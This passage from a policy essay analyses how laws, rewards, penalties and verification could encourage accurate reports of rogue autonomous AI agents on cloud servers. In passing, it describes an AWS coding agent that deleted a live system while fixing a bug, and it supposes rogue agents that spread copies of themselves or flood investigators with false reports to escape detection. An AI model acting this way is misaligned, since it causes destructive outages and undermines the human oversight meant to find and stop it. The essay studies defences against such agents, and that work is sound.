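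Claims fail partly because employers can usually give another explanation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch only weeks earlier. The company gave an unrelated reason, which the executive denies. European law makes such cases easier to win. Once employees show that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for some other reason.

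### Whether lower risk brings more reports

The best field evidence for protection without payment comes from unemployment insurance. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. When benefits rose, workers filed more complaints about workplace safety, and regulators recorded more violations and imposed more penalties, so the complaints must often have been correct. The effects were concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely. Nobody had offered the workers a reward for complaining. However, a worker who reports a dangerous machine may be the person it would injure, whereas a rogue agent seldom threatens the engineer who notices it.

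A government could apply the same idea to hosting by paying part of the salary of anyone who loses a job within, say, a year of reporting a suspected agent. If the payments covered half of the engineer's $400,000, the average cost of reporting would fall from $160,000 to $80,000, and the engineer wouldn't have to prove why the company ended the job.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales provide evidence for adding a reward. Employees who expose health-care fraud in the United States can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent of those in other industries. The gap remained after they controlled for regulation and for how many layers of management companies had. But the same Act bans retaliation, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

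Laboratory experiments can test protection by itself. Wallmeier and Promann (2025) put 147 German students into groups of three: a manager, an employee and a victim. The manager could embezzle money from the victim, and the employee could report the manager, truthfully or falsely. The manager could then share an investment with the employee or take some of the employee's money. *Immunity* meant that the manager could take nothing from an employee who had reported. *Anonymity* meant that the manager learned of the report only after making this decision. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

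| Protection | Employees who would report embezzlement | Employees who would report an honest manager | Managers who embezzled | Share of reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 13% | 41% | 79% |
| Immunity | 87% | 31% | 24% | 47% |
| Anonymity | 84% | 22% | 32% | 64% |
| Both | 89% | 54% | 8% | 13% |

Protection increased honest reporting and reduced embezzlement, although the effects of anonymity alone were not statistically significant. Protection also increased false reporting. Immunity covered false reports too, so an employee who distrusted the manager could file one as a kind of insurance. An engineer who expected to be made redundant might similarly file a false report about an ordinary customer.

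The 13 per cent in the bottom row is partly a sign of success, because little embezzlement remained to report. If 41 per cent of managers had still embezzled, just over half of the reports would have been true. Hosting is closer to the case where embezzlement continues, because protecting a host's engineers doesn't stop agents from renting its servers.

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider found a similar problem in a 2020 experiment and tested a remedy. Some employees in the experiment were unproductive and likely to be dismissed, so they could gain from filing a false report that made them harder to fire. When employees could get protection just by claiming to believe there was wrongdoing, they filed more reports, both true and false. Reports were then less reliable evidence, so prosecutors had less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. These problems were smaller when protection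 depended on facts.

A strict version of that rule would leave most cloud engineers unprotected, since they can rarely prove that an agent has no owner. A law could instead protect anyone who gave specific facts, such as the account number, the dates of the odd traffic and an unanswered request for the customer to confirm who was responsible. The engineer would keep this protection even if the suspicion was wrong. Separate penalties would apply to deliberate lies.

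### Which laws would protect a cloud engineer

In December 2026, the answer depends on where the engineer works and on whether anyone has broken a law.

| Law | Staff of compute providers | Dangers that break no law |
|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Covered | Generally not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Covered only if the company also develops frontier models | Covered for some safety staff |
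| California's general whistleblower law | Covered | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | No protection of its own | No protection of its own |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Covered | Covered if the employer endangers public health or safety |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Unclear | Covered |

The EU directive protects employees, contractors and suppliers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. They need only a reasonable suspicion, and the breach may be at another organisation they deal with through work, so the directive can protect an engineer who reports a tenant. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains, though some countries may be slow to apply this. But the AI Act mainly regulates those who develop, supply or use AI systems, so if an agent's owner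 has died, there may be nobody left who could breach the Act. An engineer whose company hid a serious break-in would have a stronger claim to protection, because the directive also covers breaches of the EU's network-security rules.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, restricts only companies that develop the largest models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two levels of protection. All of a developer's employees are protected if they report breaches of the law itself, but only staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents are protected if they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), that danger must come from the developer's own activities and threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Staff of an independent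 neocloud would therefore have no claim under SB 53, and an engineer in Google's cloud business who reported a stranger's agent would probably have none either, although Google develops frontier models.

Lawyers also disagree about what a mistreated employee could win. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises employers that staff can claim damages for any harm they suffer. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for lacking compensatory damages and expects lawsuits over the question. California's older whistleblower law is more useful for most cloud staff because it protects employees of any company who report a suspected breach of the law, even if someone other than the employer committed it.

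New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, regulates large AI developers but appears to contain no whistleblower protections. Cloud staff have more protection under the state's general labour law, which covers employees and individual contractors who reasonably believe that their employer's activity is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states, most of which protect only reports of lawbreaking. The law might cover a report about a manager who knowingly kept a dangerous tenant. It is less clear that it would cover a report about a quiet agent that had harmed nobody.

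The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would extend the "substantial and specific danger" test to AI workers nationwide. An employee could complain to the Labor Department, sue if the department did not act, and win reinstatement and double back pay (congress.wiki, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes the bill as protecting people who develop and deploy AI, so a company that only rents out servers could argue that its employees are not covered.

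The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Senators Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version appears to have become law by early December, and both will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

Another bill, introduced in October, might suit hosts better. It would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at workplaces under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). Those include most ordinary American businesses, but renting a server to an agent that pays its bills may not count as wrongdoing.

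A law on rogue agents could close these gaps by explicitly covering compute providers and protecting any report based on a reasonable belief that no responsible person controls a workload. The engineer would not have to decide before reporting whether the agent, its absent owner or the host had committed an offence.

### Confidentiality agreements, contractors and staff abroad

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Cloud staff are more likely to be bound by a promise to keep customers' affairs secret. SB 53 and the federal bill limit contracts that would silence people, but only for those they protect. A 2016 federal law lets people reveal trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only to report or investigate suspected lawbreaking.

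An engineer who copied a customer's files for the authorities could also create a privacy problem under the Stored Communications Act. The company might then have a lawful reason to dismiss the engineer, even if the report itself was protected. It would be safer to let employees give officials an account number and describe what they noticed, even if their contracts forbid it, and let officials obtain the records through a legal demand.

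Contractors often have weaker protection than employees, and a host can stop giving them work. California's lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before passing it, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The defence-bill amendment would cover them. A law for hosting should also cover them, because an outside technician who maintains the racks may notice a strange machine before the host's own staff.

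Protection is hardest to provide across borders. SB 53 applies only to employment contracts governed by California law. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation did not protect a man who had worked for Siemens in China. Karl Koch, who founded an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, notes in Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* that American regulators accept tips from abroad but have limited power to protect the people who send them.

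A government can send money abroad more easily than it can stop a foreign employer from dismissing someone. The chip-smuggling bill, for example, would pay informants of any nationality. A reward may therefore be the only useful thing the United States can offer an engineer at a foreign host, which is a good reason not to rely on protection alone.

### Anonymous reports, and why an authority should not act on all of them

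Anonymity can help people whom no law protects. The EU's tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act lets informants receive updates and answer questions without giving their names, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. Officials have seven working days to acknowledge a report and 14 to tell the informant whether they can handle it, which is slow if an agent is spreading. By the second deadline, an agent that doubled every week would have grown from one copy to about seven.

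Anonymity gives employees little protection when only a few people could have made the report. If investigators arrive the day after an engineer looks through a tenant's traffic logs, the manager can guess who called them. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, models this problem. In the model, a wrongdoer threatens to punish a potential informant if the authority intervenes. If the authority responds too readily to reports, the wrongdoer can infer from each intervention that somebody talked, which makes the threat more effective and keeps informants silent. To keep them reporting, the authority must sometimes take no action on a report or intervene without one.

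Suppose only one engineer could have reported a tenant, and the manager thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the engineer did. The table shows how confident the manager should be after an inspection that the engineer reported the tenant.

| Inspection policy | Chance that the engineer reported |
|---|---|
| After every report, and never otherwise | 100% |
| After 70% of reports, and at 20% of hosts with no report | 28% |
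| After every report, and at 20% of hosts with no report | 36% |

Random inspections also give the manager a reason not to carry out the threat, because dismissing the engineer after every inspection would often mean losing someone who had reported nothing.

Ignoring 30 per cent of reports would provide slightly more cover but leave some real agents running. The bottom row looks better for hosting, because routine inspections provide most of the cover and inspectors follow up every report. Inspecting a fifth of the 209 chip-rental companies that SemiAnalysis tracked would take about 42 visits per round. If a host has only one suspicious tenant, though, inspectors must also examine some ordinary accounts, or their choice of account will reveal that the engineer reported it.

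## How many reports would be false, and how to keep the number down

Anything that encourages people to report rogue agents will also produce some false reports. An engineer may mistake a trading firm's software for an agent with no owner. A company may report every odd customer because it fears a fine for missing a rogue agent (*defensive reporting*). Someone who wants the reward may invent a rogue agent, or start one. Better evidence reduces honest mistakes, lower fines reduce defensive reports, and punishment deters lies. But a remedy aimed at the wrong problem can do harm. For example, a heavy penalty for every false report would discourage engineers who are honestly unsure from reporting.

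Some reports will be hard to classify as correct or false. Bollinger and colleagues describe an AWS coding agent that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A report of this incident would have described the damage accurately, but a responsible company was in charge of the agent. The people running a scheme have to decide whether such reports count as correct before anyone can measure its *precision*, the share of reports that are correct.

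### Why a good detector can still be wrong most of the time

Rogue agents are probably rare among cloud customers, and their rarity alone could make most reports false. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 accounts belong to rogue agents, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other accounts. It finds 90 rogue agents but also flags about 1,000 lawful customers, so its precision is only 8 per cent. In general,

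precision = sr / [sr + f(1 − r)]

where r is the share of accounts that are rogue, s is the share of rogue agents that the detector catches, and f is the share of lawful accounts that it wrongly flags. The table shows how much depends on f. Its last column is the reward that the fully compensated host in the earlier example would need if its chance of confirmation equalled the precision.

| Lawful accounts wrongly flagged | True reports | False reports | Precision | Reward needed |
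|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | $666,000 |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% | $116,000 |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% | $61,000 |

If only ten accounts were rogue, the detector in the top row would have a precision below 1 per cent. All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

A separate check can remove most false alarms. Suppose the host using the worst of these detectors asks all 1,090 flagged customers to name a responsible person, and 95 per cent of the lawful customers and a third of the rogue agents do so. The host then reports the rest, which are 60 rogue agents and 50 lawful customers. Precision rises from 8 to 55 per cent, but 30 rogue agents that the detector had caught go unreported.

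### What happens to the reports that banks file

Banks' reports show how large a reporting system can become, but no country publishes the share that are correct. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the United States, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. The IRS's criminal investigators had at least one financial filing on the main suspect in 89 per cent of the cases they opened, but only 12 per cent of their investigations began with a filing. These filings include routine notices of large cash payments.

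The people under investigation in five FBI programmes appeared in roughly 20,000 suspicious activity reports that year, or 0.4 per cent of the total. The other 99.6 per cent were not necessarily false. Hundreds of other agencies search the same database, and a report may become useful years later.

Britain received 866,616 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2024-25, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). The Home Office's *Economic Crime Plan 2* (2025) measures the usefulness of such reports by money instead of by cases. It finds that they helped the authorities deny suspected criminals £230.4 million in the financial year ending 2023, or 36 per cent of all assets denied that year.

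Germany publishes more about outcomes. According to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*, the country's financial intelligence unit received 374,693 reports in 2025, 41 per cent more than the year before, and passed 67,024 analyses to other authorities, 24 per cent fewer. That is about 18 analyses for every 100 reports, but one analysis may draw on several reports, so the share of reports passed on may be different.

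German prosecutors also sent back 41,743 notices of how their cases ended, and in about 96 per cent of these they had dropped the case. A report can be true even if the case is dropped. The prosecutors may have lacked proof, and investigators often use the information to pursue the crime that produced the money. The unit's annual report doesn't show how often its analyses contribute to a successful prosecution.

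### A million reports that police could not use

Online services file even more reports than banks do. The *2025 CyberTipline Report* from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) counts 21.3 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. NCMEC classed more than 4.5 million of them as informational, either because the company had supplied too little information or because the images had already circulated widely. More than 10 per cent of the companies' reports didn't contain enough information to show where the offence had taken place.

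The batch most relevant to cloud providers came from Amazon. After scanning data meant for training AI models, its AI division filed more than 1.1 million reports in 2025, up from 30,759 in 2024. None of the 2025 reports gave police usable information about an offender or victim.

Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that Amazon's software compared files with a database of known abuse images, and that the company had deliberately set it to flag too much rather than too little. Amazon acknowledged that this produced a high percentage of false positives. NCMEC could not tell which matches were real because Amazon's reports included neither the file nor its digital fingerprint. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information to make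 these reports actionable.

The reporting form also misled people. Amazon had ticked a box marked "Generative AI", and for six months newspapers and politicians took its reports as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon later said that none of the material was AI-generated. A form for rogue agents with a single box marked "autonomous AI" could cause the same kind of mistake. It should have separate boxes for a break-in, a paying customer whom nobody can identify, and an agent that has disobeyed a known operator.

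Police have also complained about Meta. Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators* describes testimony from a New Mexico officer whose department received twice as many tips from Meta in 2025 as in 2024. Many of the tips lacked crucial images or text, or did not describe a crime. Officers suspect that Meta over-reports to avoid penalties under a law that expanded its duties in 2024. In *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*, Hughes and Dinzeo (2026) report that Meta's head of child safety policy also blamed federal reporting law. Companies may also want publicity. In The Record's *Senator launches inquiry into tech giants CSAM*, NCMEC complains that many large companies boast about how many reports they submit.

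A cloud company that automatically scanned its tenants for autonomous agents could overwhelm a new reporting body just as easily. The problem would probably be worse than with abuse images, because there is no database of known rogue agents to compare a tenant with.

### Why an unrewarded tip may still be true

Reward schemes look even less accurate when measured by awards per tip. In fiscal 2025 the SEC made about one award for every 300 tips, even after excluding roughly 12,000 tips from two people.

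The comparison is misleading because most awards are for tips that arrived years earlier. An accurate tip also earns nothing if the fraud is too small to meet the SEC's $1 million threshold, and it may earn nothing if SEC staff already know about the offence or don't have time to pursue it. FinCEN's whistleblower programme is an extreme example. Informants cannot apply for an award until the agency finishes writing its rules, so counting unrewarded tips as false would include all 198 new tips, complaints and referrals that the programme evaluated in fiscal 2025.

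Whistleblowers who sue under the False Claims Act have an 18.5 per cent chance of a settlement, according to the estimate described earlier. This is a better indication of quality, but an imperfect one, because companies sometimes settle weak cases and defeat strong ones. A reward scheme for reports of rogue agents could avoid this problem by recording every report as confirmed, disproved or unresolved. After a few years, hosts and engineers would have a real figure for q, the chance that investigators confirm a report.

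### How heavy fines bury useful reports

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) explains why a bank might report too much. In the model, the bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it a sometimes mistaken sign of whether the transaction is suspicious. If the government proves money laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank, but nobody punishes the bank for reporting an innocent customer. The bank also can't fit everything it knows into a short report, so the government learns little more than whether the bank reported the transaction.

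The same reasoning applies to hosts. Suppose a host has 1,000 unusual accounts, ten of them run by rogue agents, and monitoring classifies accounts correctly 90 per cent of the time. Nine rogue agents and 99 lawful customers will look suspicious, while one rogue agent and 891 lawful customers will look normal. Monitoring an account costs $50, filing a report costs $100, and the authorities have a 5 per cent chance of discovering a rogue agent that the host did not report.

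The host will monitor only if the fine is at least

(hc + m) / (aI)

and it will report even the normal-looking accounts if the fine is more than

c / (bI)

Here c is the cost of a report, m is the cost of monitoring, and I is the chance of discovery. The share of accounts that look suspicious is h (10.8 per cent), and the share that both are rogue and look suspicious is a (0.9 per cent). The chance that a normal-looking account is rogue is b (1 in 892).

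In this example, a fine below about $135,000 is too small to make monitoring worthwhile. If the fine is between that and about $1.78 million, the host reports the 108 suspicious accounts, nine of which are rogue. If the fine is larger, it reports all 1,000 accounts. The reports then don't help the authorities decide where to look, but the host has still paid for monitoring and paperwork. In Takáts' model, this outcome is worse for society than having no fines.

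Takáts also concludes that fines for not reporting should fall as the offence becomes more harmful, because governments investigate serious offences more, which already makes not reporting them riskier. If the chance of discovery in the example rose from 5 to 10 per cent, the host would start reporting everyone once the fine exceeded about $892,000.

This is a problem for a legal duty to report. In the earlier example, a fully compensated host would give up a profitable tenant only if it stood to lose at least $1.6 million otherwise. A fine that large could also make the host report many customers it has little reason to suspect, because it loses almost nothing by filing a report that officials will probably ignore.

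Takáts' evidence from American banks is consistent with the model but doesn't prove it. Fines rose steeply from the mid-1990s and banks filed more and more reports, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN warned that banks were filing reports regardless of how suspicious a transaction was. But the attacks of September 2001 changed prosecutors' priorities during the same period.

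Evidence from Italy suggests that moderate pressure on banks can work. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that banks filed more reports after an inspection, and that the extra reports were not all low-quality. This fits the middle range of the model, in which pressure makes banks look harder without making them report everyone.

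Besides lower fines, Takáts suggests a fee for each report. In the hosting example, a $100 fee would double the largest useful fine to about $3.6 million but raise the smallest only to about $159,000. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, so only companies that reported more than their share would lose money. Takáts also proposes a period without fines for banks that report well.

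### Matching the reward with a penalty for lying

Spagnolo and colleagues model reports by an employee who knows whether a company has broken the law. If the court convicts the company, the employee receives a reward, R. If the court acquits it, the employee pays a penalty, f. Courts make mistakes, convicting an innocent company with probability x and acquitting a guilty one with probability y. Leaving retaliation aside, only truthful employees gain by reporting when

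x / (1 − x) < f / R < (1 − y) / y

Suppose that courts convict 10 per cent of innocent companies and acquit 20 per cent of guilty ones. With a $110,000 reward, the penalty for reporting a company that is then acquitted must be between about $12,000 and $440,000. A lower penalty would make lying profitable, while a higher one would keep honest employees quiet because they might lose in court.

When courts are less accurate, the range of penalties that work is narrower. If they got 40 per cent of both kinds of case wrong, the penalty would have to be between about $73,000 and $165,000. Improving accuracy is the only change in the model that has no drawback. A stricter standard of proof protects innocent companies but lets more guilty ones escape, and if it is too strict, nobody reports. Spagnolo and colleagues conclude that reward schemes are unsuitable for countries with weak courts. They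 also say fraudulent reports have not been a major problem in several American schemes.

Unlike the employee in the model, an engineer at a cloud company doesn't know for certain whether a report is true. If only 8 per cent of reports were correct, a penalty for every unconfirmed report would punish about 11 honest engineers for each one who was right. A penalty for false reports should therefore apply only when officials can prove that the reporter lied, for instance that they altered a log.

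### Reports written by machines

Writing a report used to take time, which discouraged frivolous ones. In October 2024, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders warned in *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program* (Schneier on Security) that AI would remove this deterrent. Tips to the SEC can rely on public data as long as they add original analysis, so a company could use AI to search its competitors' documents and file claims against all of them. It could also send the agency large numbers of minor tips to delay an investigation of its own conduct. Ransomware groups have already threatened to report their victims to the SEC to make them pay. AI can also help officials sort tips, but Schneier and Sanders expect the extra volume to outweigh that help.

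A rogue agent could also file thousands of plausible reports about other customers, and investigators would then take longer to reach the report about the agent itself.

AI-assisted reports have already led two bug bounties to close or pause. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bounty programme at the end of January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. By Stenberg's account, fewer than one in 20 reports in 2025 had identified a real flaw. In March, HackerOne paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws found in open-source software, saying that AI was helping people find flaws faster than volunteers could fix them. A body that receives reports about AI agents could therefore be overwhelmed by true reports as well as false ones.

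Paying only for confirmed reports does not prevent false reports. If a machine can write a report for $1 and the reward is $110,000, sending one is worthwhile whenever the chance of winning the reward exceeds one in 110,000. No quick test can show that an agent has no owner, whereas a software maintainer can test a reported flaw by running the code.

### Planting an agent to claim the reward

A host, an employee or an outsider could also rent a server under a false name, start an agent on it and report it. Some signs of an autonomous agent are easy to fake. Bollinger and colleagues rate round-the-clock activity as poor evidence because it is "easily mimicked". A planted agent can be more convincing than faked signs because it really is autonomous and has no visible owner. Technical staff could examine the machine, correctly confirm this and pay the person who started the agent. That person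 might also lose control of the agent before reporting it.

Investigators therefore have to find out who started the agent as well as whether it exists. In the earlier example, staging an agent cost $20,000. Suppose that anyone caught doing this loses the reward and pays a $300,000 penalty. With a $110,000 reward, the fraud loses money on average if the chance of being caught is above 22 per cent. With a $610,000 reward, that threshold rises to 65 per cent.

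The authorities could pay compensation at once but hold back part of the reward for a few months while they traced the agent's payments. They could also look more closely at hosts that found several agents. If a host has a 1 per cent chance of receiving a rogue agent each year, and agents arrive independently, it would receive two or more in the same year only about once in 20,000 years. But real agents might gather at a host with weak identity checks, so repeated finds would justify investigating the host but not accusing it.

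### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Most useful against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum evidence for a report | Honest and defensive errors | Excludes people who know only part of the story |
| Refundable deposit | Mass-produced reports | Deters honest people who are unsure |
| Payment only on confirmation | Paying for invented agents | Doesn't limit the number of reports |
| Reporter's track record | Careless companies | Says little about someone who reports once |
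| Technical check before action | All three kinds of false report | Costs time and skilled staff |

Minimum standards have worked in banking. Since March 2026, Germany's reporting system has automatically rejected reports that leave required fields empty. In 2023 Britain raised the threshold above which banks must ask permission to handle suspect money. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* finds that banks then sent fewer requests, with no marked effect on the value of assets denied to criminals.

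The reward program could require a report of a rogue agent to include an account number, the dates of the unusual activity, payment records and the result of an attempt to contact the customer. An employee without access to all of these should still be able to report, as long as officials can get the rest from the cloud provider. The amount of computing an agent uses would be a poor threshold for reporting, because an agent on one cheap server may have copies elsewhere.

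A deposit makes mass-produced reports expensive. If the SEC had charged $100 per tip, the two people who sent about 12,000 tips would have risked $1.2 million. A machine-written report that costs $1 is worth sending if its chance of success is at least one in 110,000, and a $100 deposit would raise that threshold to about one in 1,100. But if a host lost a $1,000 deposit whenever investigators didn't confirm its report, its reward would have to be about $11,000 larger to make up for the lost deposits, at a precision of 8 per cent. It would be fairer to return the deposit for any report that met the evidence standard, even if the suspicion proved wrong, and to waive it for employees.

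NCMEC already keeps a kind of track record on companies. It tells them when their reports consistently lack substance, and its 2025 report names 12 companies that left out where the offence took place in more than half of their reports. Senator Chuck Grassley then pressed eight large companies, which sent 81 per cent of the 2025 reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. NCMEC later told him that all eight were working to improve and that their reports had become more actionable, according to the committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Criticism can therefore improve reports without a fine, at least when the companies are famous.

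Track records would be harder to build for hosts, because many may never receive a rogue agent. Officials could use the harmless test agents described earlier to measure how often a host misses an agent, and rent lawful but odd-looking accounts to measure how often it raises a false alarm. But if a detector wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of such accounts, officials would have to rent about 1,000 to expect one false alarm, so the false-alarm test would expose only very careless hosts.

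The most useful remedy is a technical team that checks reports before anyone acts on them, but only if the number of reports is manageable. If each check takes two days, the 1,090 reports in the first example would occupy about ten full-time analysts for a year, and the 190 from the better detector fewer than two. Filtering by the host saves more than it costs the public, provided the host doesn't filter out the real agents.

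The team would also have to decide what to check first. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 urgent reports in 2025, or one in 400. A report of an agent that was copying itself should go ahead of one about an odd but quiet tenant. A host should be free to shut out an intruder immediately, since the intruder has no right to be there. If the report was about a paying customer, the host could limit the account's outside connections while the team worked, which would slow an agent's spread but could alert it.

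### What a false report does to a customer

Customers rarely find out that a bank has wrongly reported them, because banks are not allowed to tell them. In one known case, according to a 2004 newspaper article cited by Takáts, a bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, the former US Senate leader and presidential candidate, for money laundering. Most people would have less chance than Dole of clearing their name.

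Losing an account can do more damage than being reported. In 2022 The New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his son's groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company reported the father and closed his account. The police found that no crime had occurred, but Google refused to restore the account, which held years of his emails and photographs.

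A cloud customer whose account is wrongly suspended could lose a whole business. Suppose hosts suspend every account they report, and each wrongly suspended customer loses $5,000. With the worst detector in the first example, lawful customers lose $5 million, or about $56,000 for each rogue agent caught. With the detector that wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent, they lose $500,000, or about $5,600 for each agent. Hosts might also stop accepting autonomous agents to avoid the trouble, which would hurt people who run them responsibly.

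The safe harbour that protects hosts makes this worse for customers, because they can't sue over an honest mistake. The government should therefore compensate customers, as it would compensate the host for a seized machine. It should also require the host to restore the account once the technical team has cleared it, and give the customer a quick way to show that a person is in charge. A secretive start-up might reasonably prefer to show this to the technical team, so that its host doesn't learn what it does.
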